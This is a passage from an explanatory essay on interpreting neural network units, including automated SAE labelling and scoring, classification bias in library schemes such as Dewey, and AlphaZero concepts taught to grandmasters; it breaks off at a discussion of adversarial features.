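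Models from different companies fall somewhere between these cases. They are trained on much of the same text, and they may share tendencies such as naming a topic and ignoring grammar or spelling. Their agreement alone is not enough to tell how independent they are.

### Several models, one unit

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the librarians' method to SAEs. A Llama, a GPT and a Gemini model each labelled 16,384 SAE entries in Gemma-2-9b, one of Google's open language models. A program splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings, which deals with the problem that Furnas and colleagues found. A phrase gets full credit if all three labellers give an equivalent, half if two do, and none if only one does. If each labeller gives one phrase and two of the three match, the consensus score is one third.

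Kim and colleagues use consensus as a proxy for reliability, because a learned feature has no known correct label to check against. They warn that consensus may reflect shared biases, so they add prediction scores and have a person check a sample of the entries. That person looks for a pattern in the passages that activate an entry before reading its labels. The medical librarians who assessed MEDLINE's program worked in the same order.

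Two of their categories are for patterns that the labels miss, either in the surface of the text, such as a shared prefix, or in its context, such as a topic or tone. A third, "noisy activation", is for entries with low consensus and no pattern that the person can see. This category is risky for discovery because an entry that tracks something real but unfamiliar would probably produce three different labels and passages with no obvious theme, and so be classed as noise.

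Labellers can also disagree because they saw different evidence. In this study, the GPT and Gemini labels came from a public database, while the Llama labels came from Kim and colleagues' own prompts. Evidence also affects labels for image models. When La Rosa and Gilpin changed only the source of the outlines, the two sets of labels shared just 56% of their concepts in the strongest range.

Labellers can also disagree when both are right. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) label a unit both from the texts that activate it and from the tokens it makes the model more likely to write. In one of their examples, a unit responds to business rivalry and bidding, but the tokens it promotes are "war" in various forms and languages. Either label alone would mislead, but together they suggest a unit for expressions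 such as "bidding war" and "trade war".

A manual comparison of the two labels covered 100 SAE entries from the smaller Gemma-2 2B and included only labels that had passed a test on both sides.

| Relation between the two labels | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The token label is a broader version of the other | 23% |
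| No clear relation | 13% |

Because every label had passed, poor labelling cannot explain most of the 59% that differed. A consensus score would still mark these entries down.

### Units with several meanings

We should also expect labellers to disagree if a unit responds to several unrelated things and each labeller notices a different one. PRISM, a method from *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025), gives each unit five labels instead of one.

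1. Collect 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the unit's activations, spread over that range instead of all from the very top.
2. Sort the passages into five groups by similarity of meaning.
3. Have a language model label each group from its 20 strongest passages.

PRISM's score for a unit is the average similarity of its five labels, which measures how unified the unit is. In GPT-2 XL, one neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning got labels as different as "indefinite articles" and quantities or time periods. In a small study, seven people labelled the same groups of passages for eight units and rated how alike their own labels were. For a GPT-2 XL neuron with diverse labels, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. Across the eight units, higher ratings mostly went with higher scores.

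Kopf and colleagues tested the labels by having a language model write ten texts for each one. A label's score is the chance that one of its texts activates the unit more strongly than a random text does, so guessing would give 0.5. The final version of the paper reports the average scores.

| Units | Best rival method with one label | PRISM, average of five labels | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
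| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE entries | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE entries | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last column, but the best of five attempts has an obvious advantage over a single attempt. The average is the fairer guide for a reader who doesn't know which of the five labels to believe, and by that measure PRISM is ahead only on GPT-2 XL, and only slightly. The SAE scores may be too low because the formula, as written, gives no credit for ties, and an SAE entry is exactly zero on most text. Even so, the results show only that for many neurons the five labels included a good one that a single-label method had not found, not that five labels are generally more accurate than one.

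The choice of five groups is arbitrary. With more groups, the best label improved but the average got worse, because coherent patterns were split between groups. Kopf and colleagues also acknowledge that PRISM can describe only what natural language expresses easily, which may exclude algorithms or complex grammatical structures.

### Scoring a label by what it predicts

A prediction test checks a label against the unit's activations, which measuring agreement between labellers does not do. In the original version, which Feldhus and Kopf trace to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023, a language model reads a label and a passage and predicts how strongly the unit responds to each token. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Of the 307,200 neurons that Bills and colleagues labelled in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 had labels that scored 0.8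 or more.

Later tests ask for simpler judgements. Kim and colleagues use two of them. For the detection score, the judge decides whether each passage activates the unit, in a mixture of passages that do and randomly chosen passages that don't. For the fuzzing score, someone has marked certain tokens in passages that do activate the unit, and the judge decides whether these are the tokens it responds to or random ones. (Methods that describe a whole activation have another test, which is to rebuild the activation from the description.)

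The weak point of detection is its use of random passages, which rarely reveal that a label is too broad. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 passages, all of them Spanish legal disclaimers. The labeller calls it "Spanish text", which fits those 100 passages and 300 others. A judge who applies this label perfectly gets all the firing passages right. Only 300 of the 9,900 non-firing passages, or 3%, are Spanish, so the judge gets 97% of these right. If the test uses equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, the score is about 98.5%. Yet the feature fires on only a quarter of the passages that the label fits.

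| Score | "Spanish text" | "Spanish legal disclaimers" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of firing passages that fit the label) | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy, equal numbers of firing and random non-firing | 98.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy, all 10,000 passages | 97% | 100% |
| Correlation, all passages | 0.49 | 1 |
| F1, all passages | 0.40 | 1 |
| IoU, all passages | 0.25 | 1 |
| Precision (share of fitting passages that fire) | 25% | 100% |

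F1 combines precision and recall, and is the same calculation as Rolling's measure. Plain accuracy on all the passages would not solve the problem, because a label that fitted none of them would score 99%.

A language model acting as judge will often make enough other mistakes to obscure the difference between 98.5% and 100%. A small test can miss the difference entirely. If it includes only 20 non-firing passages, there is a better than even chance that none of them is Spanish, and "Spanish text" then gets a perfect score. The difference also shrinks when the feature and the label are rarer. If each fitted a tenth as many passages, the score on a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages would rise to about 99.85%, while precision would still be 25%.

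### Tests that catch a broad label

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scoring methods for this fault. They took labels known to fit, randomly doubled the number of items each one covered, and recorded how often the score fell noticeably. They repeated the test with half of each label's items removed, to imitate a label that is too narrow.

| Score | Noticed extra items | Noticed missing items |
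|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 98.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 53.7% | 98.7% |
| Correlation, half the items from the top activations | 60.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 99.8% | 45.7% |
| Correlation, all items | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| F1 | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| IoU | 99.8% | 93.6% |

Balanced accuracy corresponds to the test on equal numbers in the Spanish example. The same correlation formula passes or fails depending only on how the researcher picks the items. The failures come mainly from rare units. In simulations, every score except recall detected the extra items for units active on more than 10% of inputs. SAE entries are designed to activate rarely, so the popular tests are least reliable for the units researchers most often test. Random extra items are an artificial kind of breadth, but Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results with real broader categories.

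Scoring every passage takes a lot of work, and a small random sample is not enough. In the Spanish example, 100 random passages would contain about one that fires. Choosing non-firing passages that resemble the firing ones takes less work. The label "Spanish text" fits both Spanish disclaimers and other Spanish passages, so if the judge had to separate equal numbers of each, accuracy would drop from 98.5% to 50%. It is hard to know which near misses to include, because someone has to suspect that the label is too broad or use a program to find similar passages.

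A test can also start from the label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a language model write five sentences that fit a label and five that do not, and pass the label if the first five activate the unit more on average. Ordinary Spanish sentences would probably not activate the disclaimer feature, so the label "Spanish" would fail. But "Spanish disclaimers for medicines" would pass, although it is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues find this bias towards narrow labels in every test that relies on generated text, since the generated examples never cover everything a unit responds to. A single score can detect both the false alarms of a broad label and the omissions of a narrow one only if it takes account of precision and recall.

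Predicting when a unit responds is also different from predicting what it does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a unit, let the model write, and asked a judge to pick the resulting text from three candidates using only the label. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. For one set of SAE entries in Gemma-2, labels based on activating texts passed the sentence test 56.6% of the time and this output test 49.2% of the time. Labels based on promoted tokens did worse on the sentence test (50.1%) but better on the output test (56.5%). When a labeller had all the evidence, its labels passed the sentence test 66.6% of the time and the output test 64.9% of the time, so about a third still failed each test.

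### One label for a hundred units

Even a label that passes all these tests may not distinguish its unit from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE entries that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels and gave 101 entries the label "plural nouns". Knowing an entry's label narrowed the 722 possibilities to the equivalent of about seven. Some of the experts' notes recorded distinctions that the labels left out, for example that one "plural nouns" entry was active in algebra and another in scientific writing.

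These figures probably overstate the problem. The entries come from two models and many layers, and both models can have an entry for plural nouns without the label being at fault. Most of the most common labels also concern singular and plural, so the collection seems concentrated on one area of grammar. But some of the sharing is within a single layer, where nine entries had the label "promotes plural verb forms".

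Detection cannot show whether a label also fits other units, because the judge never sees a second unit. If another unit fired only on Spanish recipes, "Spanish text" could score 98.5% for that one too. McCann proposes a test in which the judge compares passages that each activate only one of two similar units, and picks those that match the label. A label that fits both units would score about 50%. McCann has not yet run the test on real labels, and estimates that it would need about 32 times as many judgements as detection.

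McCann also cites work by Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on models with random weights got scores similar to those from trained models. A model with random weights has learned nothing, but it still responds to some words more than others, and a label can predict that pattern correctly. A good score therefore does not establish that the unit represents a concept the model learned in training.

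Finally, a score applies only to the kind of text used in the test. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) points out that existing tests use a single language and never check whether a label still holds when the same content appears in another language or script. If every disclaimer in the probe dataset is in Spanish, no test on that dataset can show whether the feature would also fire on disclaimers in Portuguese. The paper uses Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, to separate the effect of a new script from that of a new language.

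## Bias built into categories

Labellers can agree with one another, and their labels can predict a unit's activity well, even if the vocabulary they share divides some subjects far more finely than others. Ontology bias is a slant in the distinctions a vocabulary draws: which subjects it splits into detail, which it lumps together and which it treats as the normal case. (An ontology, in this sense, is a structured list of the kinds of things there are.)

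Ontology bias differs from poor coverage, where a term is missing, and from labeller error, where the vocabulary has the right term but the labeller picks another. For example, MeSH has both "Male" and "Female" as routine terms. Human indexers gave both to six of the papers that Chen and colleagues examined, yet the indexing program ranked "Male" above "Female" in all six, with average positions of 7 and 32.5. Six papers are very few, but any slant here comes from the program, because MeSH treats the sexes alike.

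A vocabulary can cover everything and still be biased. For example, a library scheme could have a number for every religion but spread Christianity over six main divisions and put all the rest in one called "other". This would make Christianity the main subject. Bias and gaps in coverage overlap, since a scheme that divides Islam coarsely also lacks terms for narrow Islamic subjects. But bias concerns how the gaps are distributed across subjects, rather than whether any single term is missing.

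### What critics of library headings found

In 1971 the librarian Sanford Berman published *Prejudices and Antipathies*, an attack on the Library of Congress's subject headings about people. Tignor, in *Critical Cataloging*, counts 225 suggested changes. Durusau (2010), in *Contra Berman*, quotes several of them, including demands to delete "Jewish question" and "Yellow peril". An indexer who applied "Jewish question" correctly would still file the book under the premise that Jews are a problem to solve. Knowlton found in *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies* that the Library had made many of Berman's changes and left other headings alone.

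Rewording a heading does not change its place in the classification scheme. Olson (1998), in *Mapping Beyond Dewey's Boundaries*, is concerned with that placement and argues that classifications marginalise some topics, by confining them to ghettoes or scattering them across the system, and exclude others completely. Only the excluded topics lack coverage. Olson and Ward (2013), in *Ghettoes and Diaspora in Classification*, use women's studies and feminism as examples of subjects that the Dewey Decimal Classification represents badly.

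Other topics have headings, but as exceptions to a norm. *Quantifying Bias in Hierarchical Category Systems* (Warburton, Kemp and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Library of Congress heading for "engineers" that has a subheading for "women engineers" but none for male ones. Likewise, "God" without a qualifier means the Christian God.

Warburton and colleagues also looked for something like Olson's ghettoes in 1.95 million books whose authors' gender they could determine. In most of the categories they compared, books by men were spread more evenly across subcategories than books by women. Under handicrafts in the Library of Congress Classification, for instance, women's books mostly fell under home crafts and clothing. This pattern could reflect what women wrote, or could get published, rather than how the scheme divides the subject. But the difference was larger in Dewey than in the Library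 of Congress Classification for the same books, so Dewey's categories probably account for some of it.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), describe residual categories, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". A residual category gives every item a place, which makes a scheme look complete. But its members may have nothing in common except that the scheme has no better place for them. *Sociohistorical Recommendations for the Reclassification of Pentecostalism* (Stewart, 2019) traces a Dewey index entry that sends Pentecostal assemblies to 289.9, within a catch-all number for "other" denominations, although Pentecostalism now has hundreds of millions of followers.

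### Religion in the Dewey Decimal Classification

The Dewey Decimal Classification has ten main classes, each with ten divisions of ten numbers, and adds digits after a decimal point for narrower subjects. Religion is numbered 200 to 299. OCLC (2024), which owns the scheme, showed the original divisions beside the current ones in a presentation to cataloguers.

| Division | 1876 | Today |
|---|---|---|
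| 200 | Theology | Religion |
| 210 | Natural theology | Philosophy and theory of religion |
| 220 | Bible | The Bible |
| 230 | Doctrinal theology | Christianity |
| 240 | Practical and devotional | Christian practice and observance |
| 250 | Homiletical and pastoral | Christian pastoral practice and religious orders |
| 260 | Institutions and missions | Christian organisations, social work and worship |
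| 270 | Ecclesiastical history | History of Christianity |
| 280 | Christian sects | Christian denominations |
| 290 | Non-Christian religions | Other religions |

Christianity has six of the ten divisions in the Dewey Decimal religion class, or seven with the Bible, which makes 60 or 70 of the 100 whole numbers. KMWorld's *Free Dewey!* puts the figure at 88, apparently by treating most of the general numbers below 220 as Christian too. Judaism and Islam have one number each, and Buddhism and Hinduism have only decimals. The same article defends OCLC's staff as open-minded professionals, which they may well be, but ontology bias is a property of the list and doesn't depend on what its editors intend.

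The imbalance is greater among the narrower categories. In *Quantifying Bias in Library Classification Systems*, Warburton, Kemp and colleagues (2023) tagged categories as western or non-western, counting Judaism as western and Islam as non-western. In Dewey's religion class, 87% of the tagged categories were western, compared with 68% in the Library of Congress Classification. Western branches of Dewey's religion class had about 197 categories beneath them on average, and non-western branches had about 23.

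One defence is literary warrant, since American libraries hold many books on Christianity. Warburton and colleagues reply that the average non-western religion category in Dewey has a larger share of books than the average western one, 1.10% against 0.17%. But these seem to be shares of each group's own books, because their figures for whole branches equal 100% divided by the number of branches (11.1% for nine western branches, 9.1% for eleven non-western ones). If so, the group with fewer categories will usually have the higher share per category, however many books it has, and the comparison cannot settle the question.

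Two other results are better evidence. Warburton and colleagues placed the same roughly 3.3 million books in both schemes, so the books alone can hardly explain why Dewey is 19 points more western than the other scheme. Demand doesn't explain the gap either, since borrowers took out 44% of the available non-western religion books in 2007 and 28% of the western ones.

According to *Religions in the Dewey classification*, Dewey's religion class hardly changed between 1876 and Edition 21 (1996). In that edition, OCLC began a two-edition plan to reduce Christian bias by moving and expanding topics, and it completed the plan in the next. The plan had a limited effect on the outline, where three divisions got more general names but Christianity kept its six divisions.

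OCLC later went further and published an arrangement that orders religions by region and period. Libraries can use it or keep the standard numbers. OCLC's *200 Religion Class* gives the arrangement's purpose as "to reduce Christian bias".

| Religion | Standard numbers | Optional numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 230–289 (60 numbers) | 252–279 (28) |
| Islam | 297 (1) | 281–298 (18) |
| Religions of Indic origin | 294 (1) | 223–229 (7) |
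| Judaism | 296 (1) | 251 (1) |
| Religions of Chinese origin | 299.51 (part of one) | 221 (1) |
| Native North American religions | 299.7 (part of one) | 239.7 (part of one) |

Every religion in the table has a number in both arrangements, so a check of coverage would show no difference between them. The optional arrangement distributes numbers more evenly, but Judaism still has one number and native North American religions still share theirs.

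### The case for stable, imperfect categories

Changing a classification means relabelling what it already contains. At the public library in Lawrence, Kansas, five people moved about 2,500 books, recordings and DVDs to the optional arrangement in a week. That is a small job for one town, but at the same rate, one person would need 2,000 weeks, or about 40 years, to relabel a research library's million items on religion.

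Changing categories also makes it harder to compare libraries. A shared standard like Dewey is useful partly because so many others use it. Warburton and colleagues cite OCLC's figure that libraries in at least 138 countries use Dewey, though *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)* argues that this success exceeds the scheme's academic quality. In most libraries a book at 230 is about Christianity, but in a library that has switched, it is about religions of African, native American or Australian origin. Changes also break comparisons over time, as happened when MeSH introduced "Abdominal Fat".

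A program can relabel every unit in a neural network from a new list of concepts, so changing the list takes little work, but it makes new results harder to compare with old ones. Bau and colleagues, for example, compared networks by how many Broden concepts their neurons matched, and a count from a different list would measure something else. Researchers can keep the comparison by labelling each unit from both lists. Lawrence's cataloguers likewise made a table that translates the standard numbers into the optional ones.

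### Lists made of things

About 95% of Broden's concepts are things or places, which makes it about as lopsided as Dewey's religion class. It has no relations, such as "inside" or "larger than", and no procedures, such as counting, because annotators made it by outlining areas of pictures, and these concepts can't be outlined.

A list like this biases labels towards nouns, even when no noun fits. If a neuron responds to something the list lacks, and overlaps with each listed term only by chance, the best match will name a thing or a place about 95% of the time. A researcher who counted the labels of many such neurons would conclude that the network mostly detects objects, when the count only reflects the make-up of the list.

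When a vocabulary has no term for a visual pattern, a neuron that detects the pattern can be labelled as detecting objects that contain it. Network Dissection labelled a neuron for horizontal lines "crosswalk", and Mu and Andreas labelled one for vertical rails "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Each mistake comes from a missing concept, and the vocabulary is biased because so many of the missing concepts are patterns. This bias also distorts comparisons between layers, because neurons in the lowest layers respond to many colours and textures that the Broden dataset lacks.

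A list of common English words is less lopsided, since it includes "between" and "counting", but these words help only if the matching program can tell which pictures or passages they apply to. Procedures are probably the hardest to label. A unit that carries a digit during addition responds to sums that visibly share only the presence of numbers, so it is likely to get the label "numbers".

### When a describing model prefers the usual answer

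Free-text descriptions don't require a fixed list of concepts, but a language model that writes them can still favour some distinctions over others. One test of this uses Patchscopes, a method in which a model describes its own activations. The model reads a sentence, and a program copies the activation at one word into a second prompt, in place of a meaningless placeholder. The model then answers a question about the inserted activation.

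In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences about objects with unusual properties, such as purple broccoli. They copied the activation at "broccoli" into a question about whether the placeholder's colour was green or purple, then repeated the question with the options swapped. The models often answered "green". Correct answers were on average 18.84% less common for objects with a strongly expected colour than for other objects, with drops ranging from 11.84% to 28.47% across four models.

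They also tested gender, culture and age, always with objects, names or occupations for which the model had a clear preference. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the four models; chance is 50%.

| Property | Correct, ordinary Patchscopes | Correct, with a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 23–48% | 49–73% |
| Gender | 0–35% | 46–76% |
| Culture | 10–46% | 40–74% |
| Age | 50–67% | 50–78% |

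The gender results resemble the heading for women engineers because the models fall back on whichever gender they treat as the default. When the models answered freely instead of choosing between two options, the rate for colour fell to 5–18%.

Word frequency explains part of the bias. For the smallest model, each standard deviation increase in the gap between how often the two colours occur with the object in ordinary text raised the odds of a biased answer about ninefold. But frequency alone was poor at predicting which objects would produce biased answers, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

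The correction repeats the question with the ordinary word "broccoli" and subtracts the model's usual preference. Suppose the inserted activation gives "green" a score of 3 and "purple" 2.5, while the ordinary word gives them 4 and 1. Doubling the first pair and subtracting the second leaves 2 for "green" and 4 for "purple", so the answer changes from "green" to "purple". The gains in the table may overstate how well the method works, because the unusual answer was always right in these tests, and a method that only penalized the usual answer would also do well. The correction also requires knowing which word the activation came from.

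By the definitions above, this is labeller error, since English has both "green" and "purple". But free text has no list of categories to inspect, so the describing model's habits bias its descriptions as a biased list would. Those habits come from the model's training text and, in natural language autoencoders, also from the summaries used to start their training.

### "Sentiment" as a label and as a hypothesis

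Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers who study neural networks want to find human-like concepts in them, and so judge too generously whether a unit matches one. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", which OpenAI reported in 2017. Its activity corresponded reasonably well to whether sentences in a standard test collection were positive or negative.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that "sentiment" is not a bad label for a neuron at first glance, but readers may apply the word's full human meaning and assume that the neuron also handles sarcasm or mixed feelings as a person would. They would write "sentiment" with a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that the neuron probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. This proposal is part of their wider case for coining new words, but they do not test whether such labels make researchers more careful.

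A familiar label also has an advantage over an invented word, because researchers can test it without first having to explain what it means. If the neuron represents sentiment, raising its value should make the model write more positively. When OpenAI's researchers changed the value, the model's product reviews became positive or negative depending on the value they set.

Passing that test shows that the neuron influences sentiment, but a neuron for "approval of a product" would pass it too. The choice of tests can therefore reintroduce confirmation bias. Researchers can avoid this by looking for cases where rival labels predict different results, such as sarcastic praise, which uses positive words to express a negative meaning. Gong, Huang and Wang used Concept Lens to compare sarcastic and sincere uses of an expression, and the phrase "humour or irony" ranked much higher for the sarcastic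 use. Their concept swaps are a further test, because a merely plausible label would not change the model's answers.

### Auditing a concept list

An overall coverage figure can hide bias in a concept list. Suppose people describe 200 units before seeing any labels, and find that 100 respond to objects and 100 to patterns. One list has terms for 85 of the object units and 30 of the pattern units, while another has terms for 58 and 57. Both cover 57.5% of the units, but the first would give a badly distorted picture of the network because it leaves out most of the pattern units.

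An audit of the concept vocabulary would sort both its terms and a sample of units that people have described independently by kind (objects, patterns, relations, procedures) and by subject area.

1. *Coverage by kind.* The share of each kind of concept that has an exact term.
2. *Detail.* The number of narrower terms under each broad one.
3. *Crowding.* The number of units that share a label. This should be a plain count, to avoid the problem with Dewey's percentages.
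4. *Defaults.* Whether a term such as "engineer" really applies equally to men and women, or only to the group without a heading of its own.
5. *Leftovers.* Which kinds of units end up under "other" or get no label.
6. *Changes of kind.* How often a unit that people describe as a pattern gets the name of an object, and the reverse.

Auditors would have to test the labeller separately, using units whose correct terms are known to be on the list. Otherwise they could blame the list for a bias towards "Male" that comes from the labeller.

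Warburton and colleagues applied the second measure to WordNet, a database of English words that includes 19 domestic mammal species and 309 wild ones. Domestic species have an average of 20 narrower terms each, compared with 0.13 for wild species. Warburton and colleagues point out that this preference for domestic species is not necessarily harmful, because people talk about dogs more than about most wild animals.

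The hardest choice in an audit is what to count as unbiased. Warburton and colleagues assumed an even split between western and non-western categories, but noted that world population would justify giving more space to the non-western ones. When the categories are used to interpret a network, the natural baseline is the set of distinctions the network makes. ImageNet, whose categories come from WordNet, includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a list full of dog breeds may suit a network trained on ImageNet very well, even though it is a biased account of mammals.

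## Concepts without a human word

Any English speaker could supply most of the terms missing from the lists described so far. Networks may also use concepts for which English has no word, but discussions of this possibility often conflate four situations.

| Situation | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller's list lacks the term | "Pet", for the neuron that responds to dogs and cats | Adding the term |
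| The model's training text lacked the word | "Rug", for a model that learned from one child's experience | A word list from elsewhere |
| People can describe the concept only at length | A chess plan that takes a paragraph to explain | A long description or a new word |
| People cannot grasp the concept even from examples | Perhaps some patterns in images | Unknown |

"Pet" and "rug" are ordinary words that happened to be missing from a list or some training text. A concept is alien in a strong sense only if people need a long description to express it or cannot grasp it at all.

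*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as any property whose value some function of the machine determines, from "the machine refuses to answer" to "neuron 1383 fires". It proposes testing whether people understand a concept by having them predict its value for new examples. Someone who predicts well has grasped the concept, even if they can't put it into words. Failure is harder to interpret, because the teaching may have been poor.

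### A model with a child's vocabulary

*Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* examines a model that learned to match 600,285 video frames, filmed from one young child's viewpoint, with 37,500 things adults said to the child. The researchers labelled its neurons using CLIP-Dissect and a list of 30,427 words. Some neurons were labelled with the names of objects the adults had never mentioned, such as "rug".

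To check these labels, the researchers showed the model four pictures and took the one that most activated the "rug" neuron as its answer. The answer was right 76.8% of the time for objects missing from the speech and 79.5% for objects in it. Guessing would give 25%. These scores are probably too high, because the test covered only objects for which the labelling had found a neuron and used the same collection of pictures as the labelling. Some labels are also accidental, since the labelling matched neurons to about 28% of the object names even when the model had random weights, compared with slightly under half for the trained model.

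A second model, trained on the same child's video without any speech, scored 78.0% on the objects not named in the speech, so visual experience alone was enough to learn these concepts. But a search that uses a list of English words cannot find a concept that has no English word.

### Finding unnamed concepts in AlphaZero

Chess offers a better chance of finding such a concept, because programs play it much better than people and can learn it without studying human games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in this network that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

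They started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. The ideas that matter in such positions probably emerged late in training. In each position, the search prefers one line of play to the others. The method assumes that the preferred line contains more of some concept than the rejected lines, or less of it if the plan is to prevent something. It then looks for a direction in activation space that captures the difference. Let $z^+_t$ be the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and $z^-_{t,j}$ the activation at the same point in a rejected line that branched off at move j. When the plan is to increase the concept, its direction v solves

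$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z^+_t \ge v\cdot z^-_{t,j}\ \text{ for all } t \text{ and } j.$$

Minimising $\|v\|_1$ favours directions that use few neurons, which should help isolate one idea. As printed, the condition also allows v to be zero everywhere, so the working version must somehow exclude this. The method doesn't need a list of concepts. It ignores pairs of lines that the search rated about equally good, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

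Many of the resulting directions represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice, first for teachability. For each concept, they collected positions that exemplify it and chose as the student the latest training checkpoint of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. In the published examples, the student improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples brought it to a level that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play to reach. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

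The second filter was novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from human games. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those for human games 7,857, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games do not. To score a single concept, they compared how well k directions from each set could rebuild v:

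$$\text{novelty}(v)=\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u^{\text{human}}_i\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u^{\text{AZ}}_i\Big\|^2.$$

Here the u are the basis directions for each set of games, and the β and γ are the best-fitting weights. A concept passed if the error was larger with the human directions at every value of k tested. This filter removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

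The novelty score is only a rough guide to what people know. The concepts came from AlphaZero's games, so the comparison is biased towards rating them as new. Grandmasters may also understand ideas that seldom appear in their games. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical measure because any description in words would resemble existing concepts, making it hard to judge whether an idea was new.

### What the grandmasters learned

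All four grandmasters hold or have held a world title. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but reports their results anonymously. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

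| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. Because the changes are whole numbers, any set that fits these counts has a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more of the ten that changed would rise about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is modest.

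It is also unclear what improved, because no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions between the tests. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, but argue that players at this level do so anyway. But the scoring may understate what the players learned, since according to the preprint, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments and then chose a different one.

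One puzzle shows what a new concept might look like. A grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, before bringing it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. White can later sacrifice the queen for a lasting advantage, which would lose if the pawn had not moved. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but AlphaZero's way of combining them surprised the grandmaster, who called a related plan "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's calculations, and two of four afterwards.

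It seems that people can describe this concept only at length. Its parts have names, and the description above gives some idea of it, but Schut and colleagues warn that their explanations may not capture its full depth. To get around the lack of words, they taught with examples. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports something similar on a larger scale in Go, where human play has improved as people adopted ideas from superhuman programs.

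The teachability filter limits what the experiment can show about concepts beyond human grasp, because grandmasters never saw a concept that another version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples. A search for concepts that people cannot grasp would have to start with the 97.6% that the filter removed, although that group also includes concepts the student already knew. Passing the filter also does not guarantee that people can learn a concept, because the student shares AlphaZero's design.

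The preprint describes a grandmaster who apparently failed to learn a concept that involves valuing space above material. The player found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle, but in a last-round puzzle rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. The concept may be too hard, or it may only take more than a few examples to learn.

### Patterns in images that people cannot see

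Image classifiers may use features that are harder for people to grasp. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misjudge it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a photograph of a panda that looks unchanged to people after the alteration, but that a network labels a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these errors, which researchers had tended to treat as glitches, come from patterns that do help to classify ordinary pictures.

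Take a network that sorts pictures into two classes, and let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature f, in their sense, gives each picture x a number. It is useful if it tends to agree with the correct class, and robust if it still does so after the worst alteration δ that an adversary may make:

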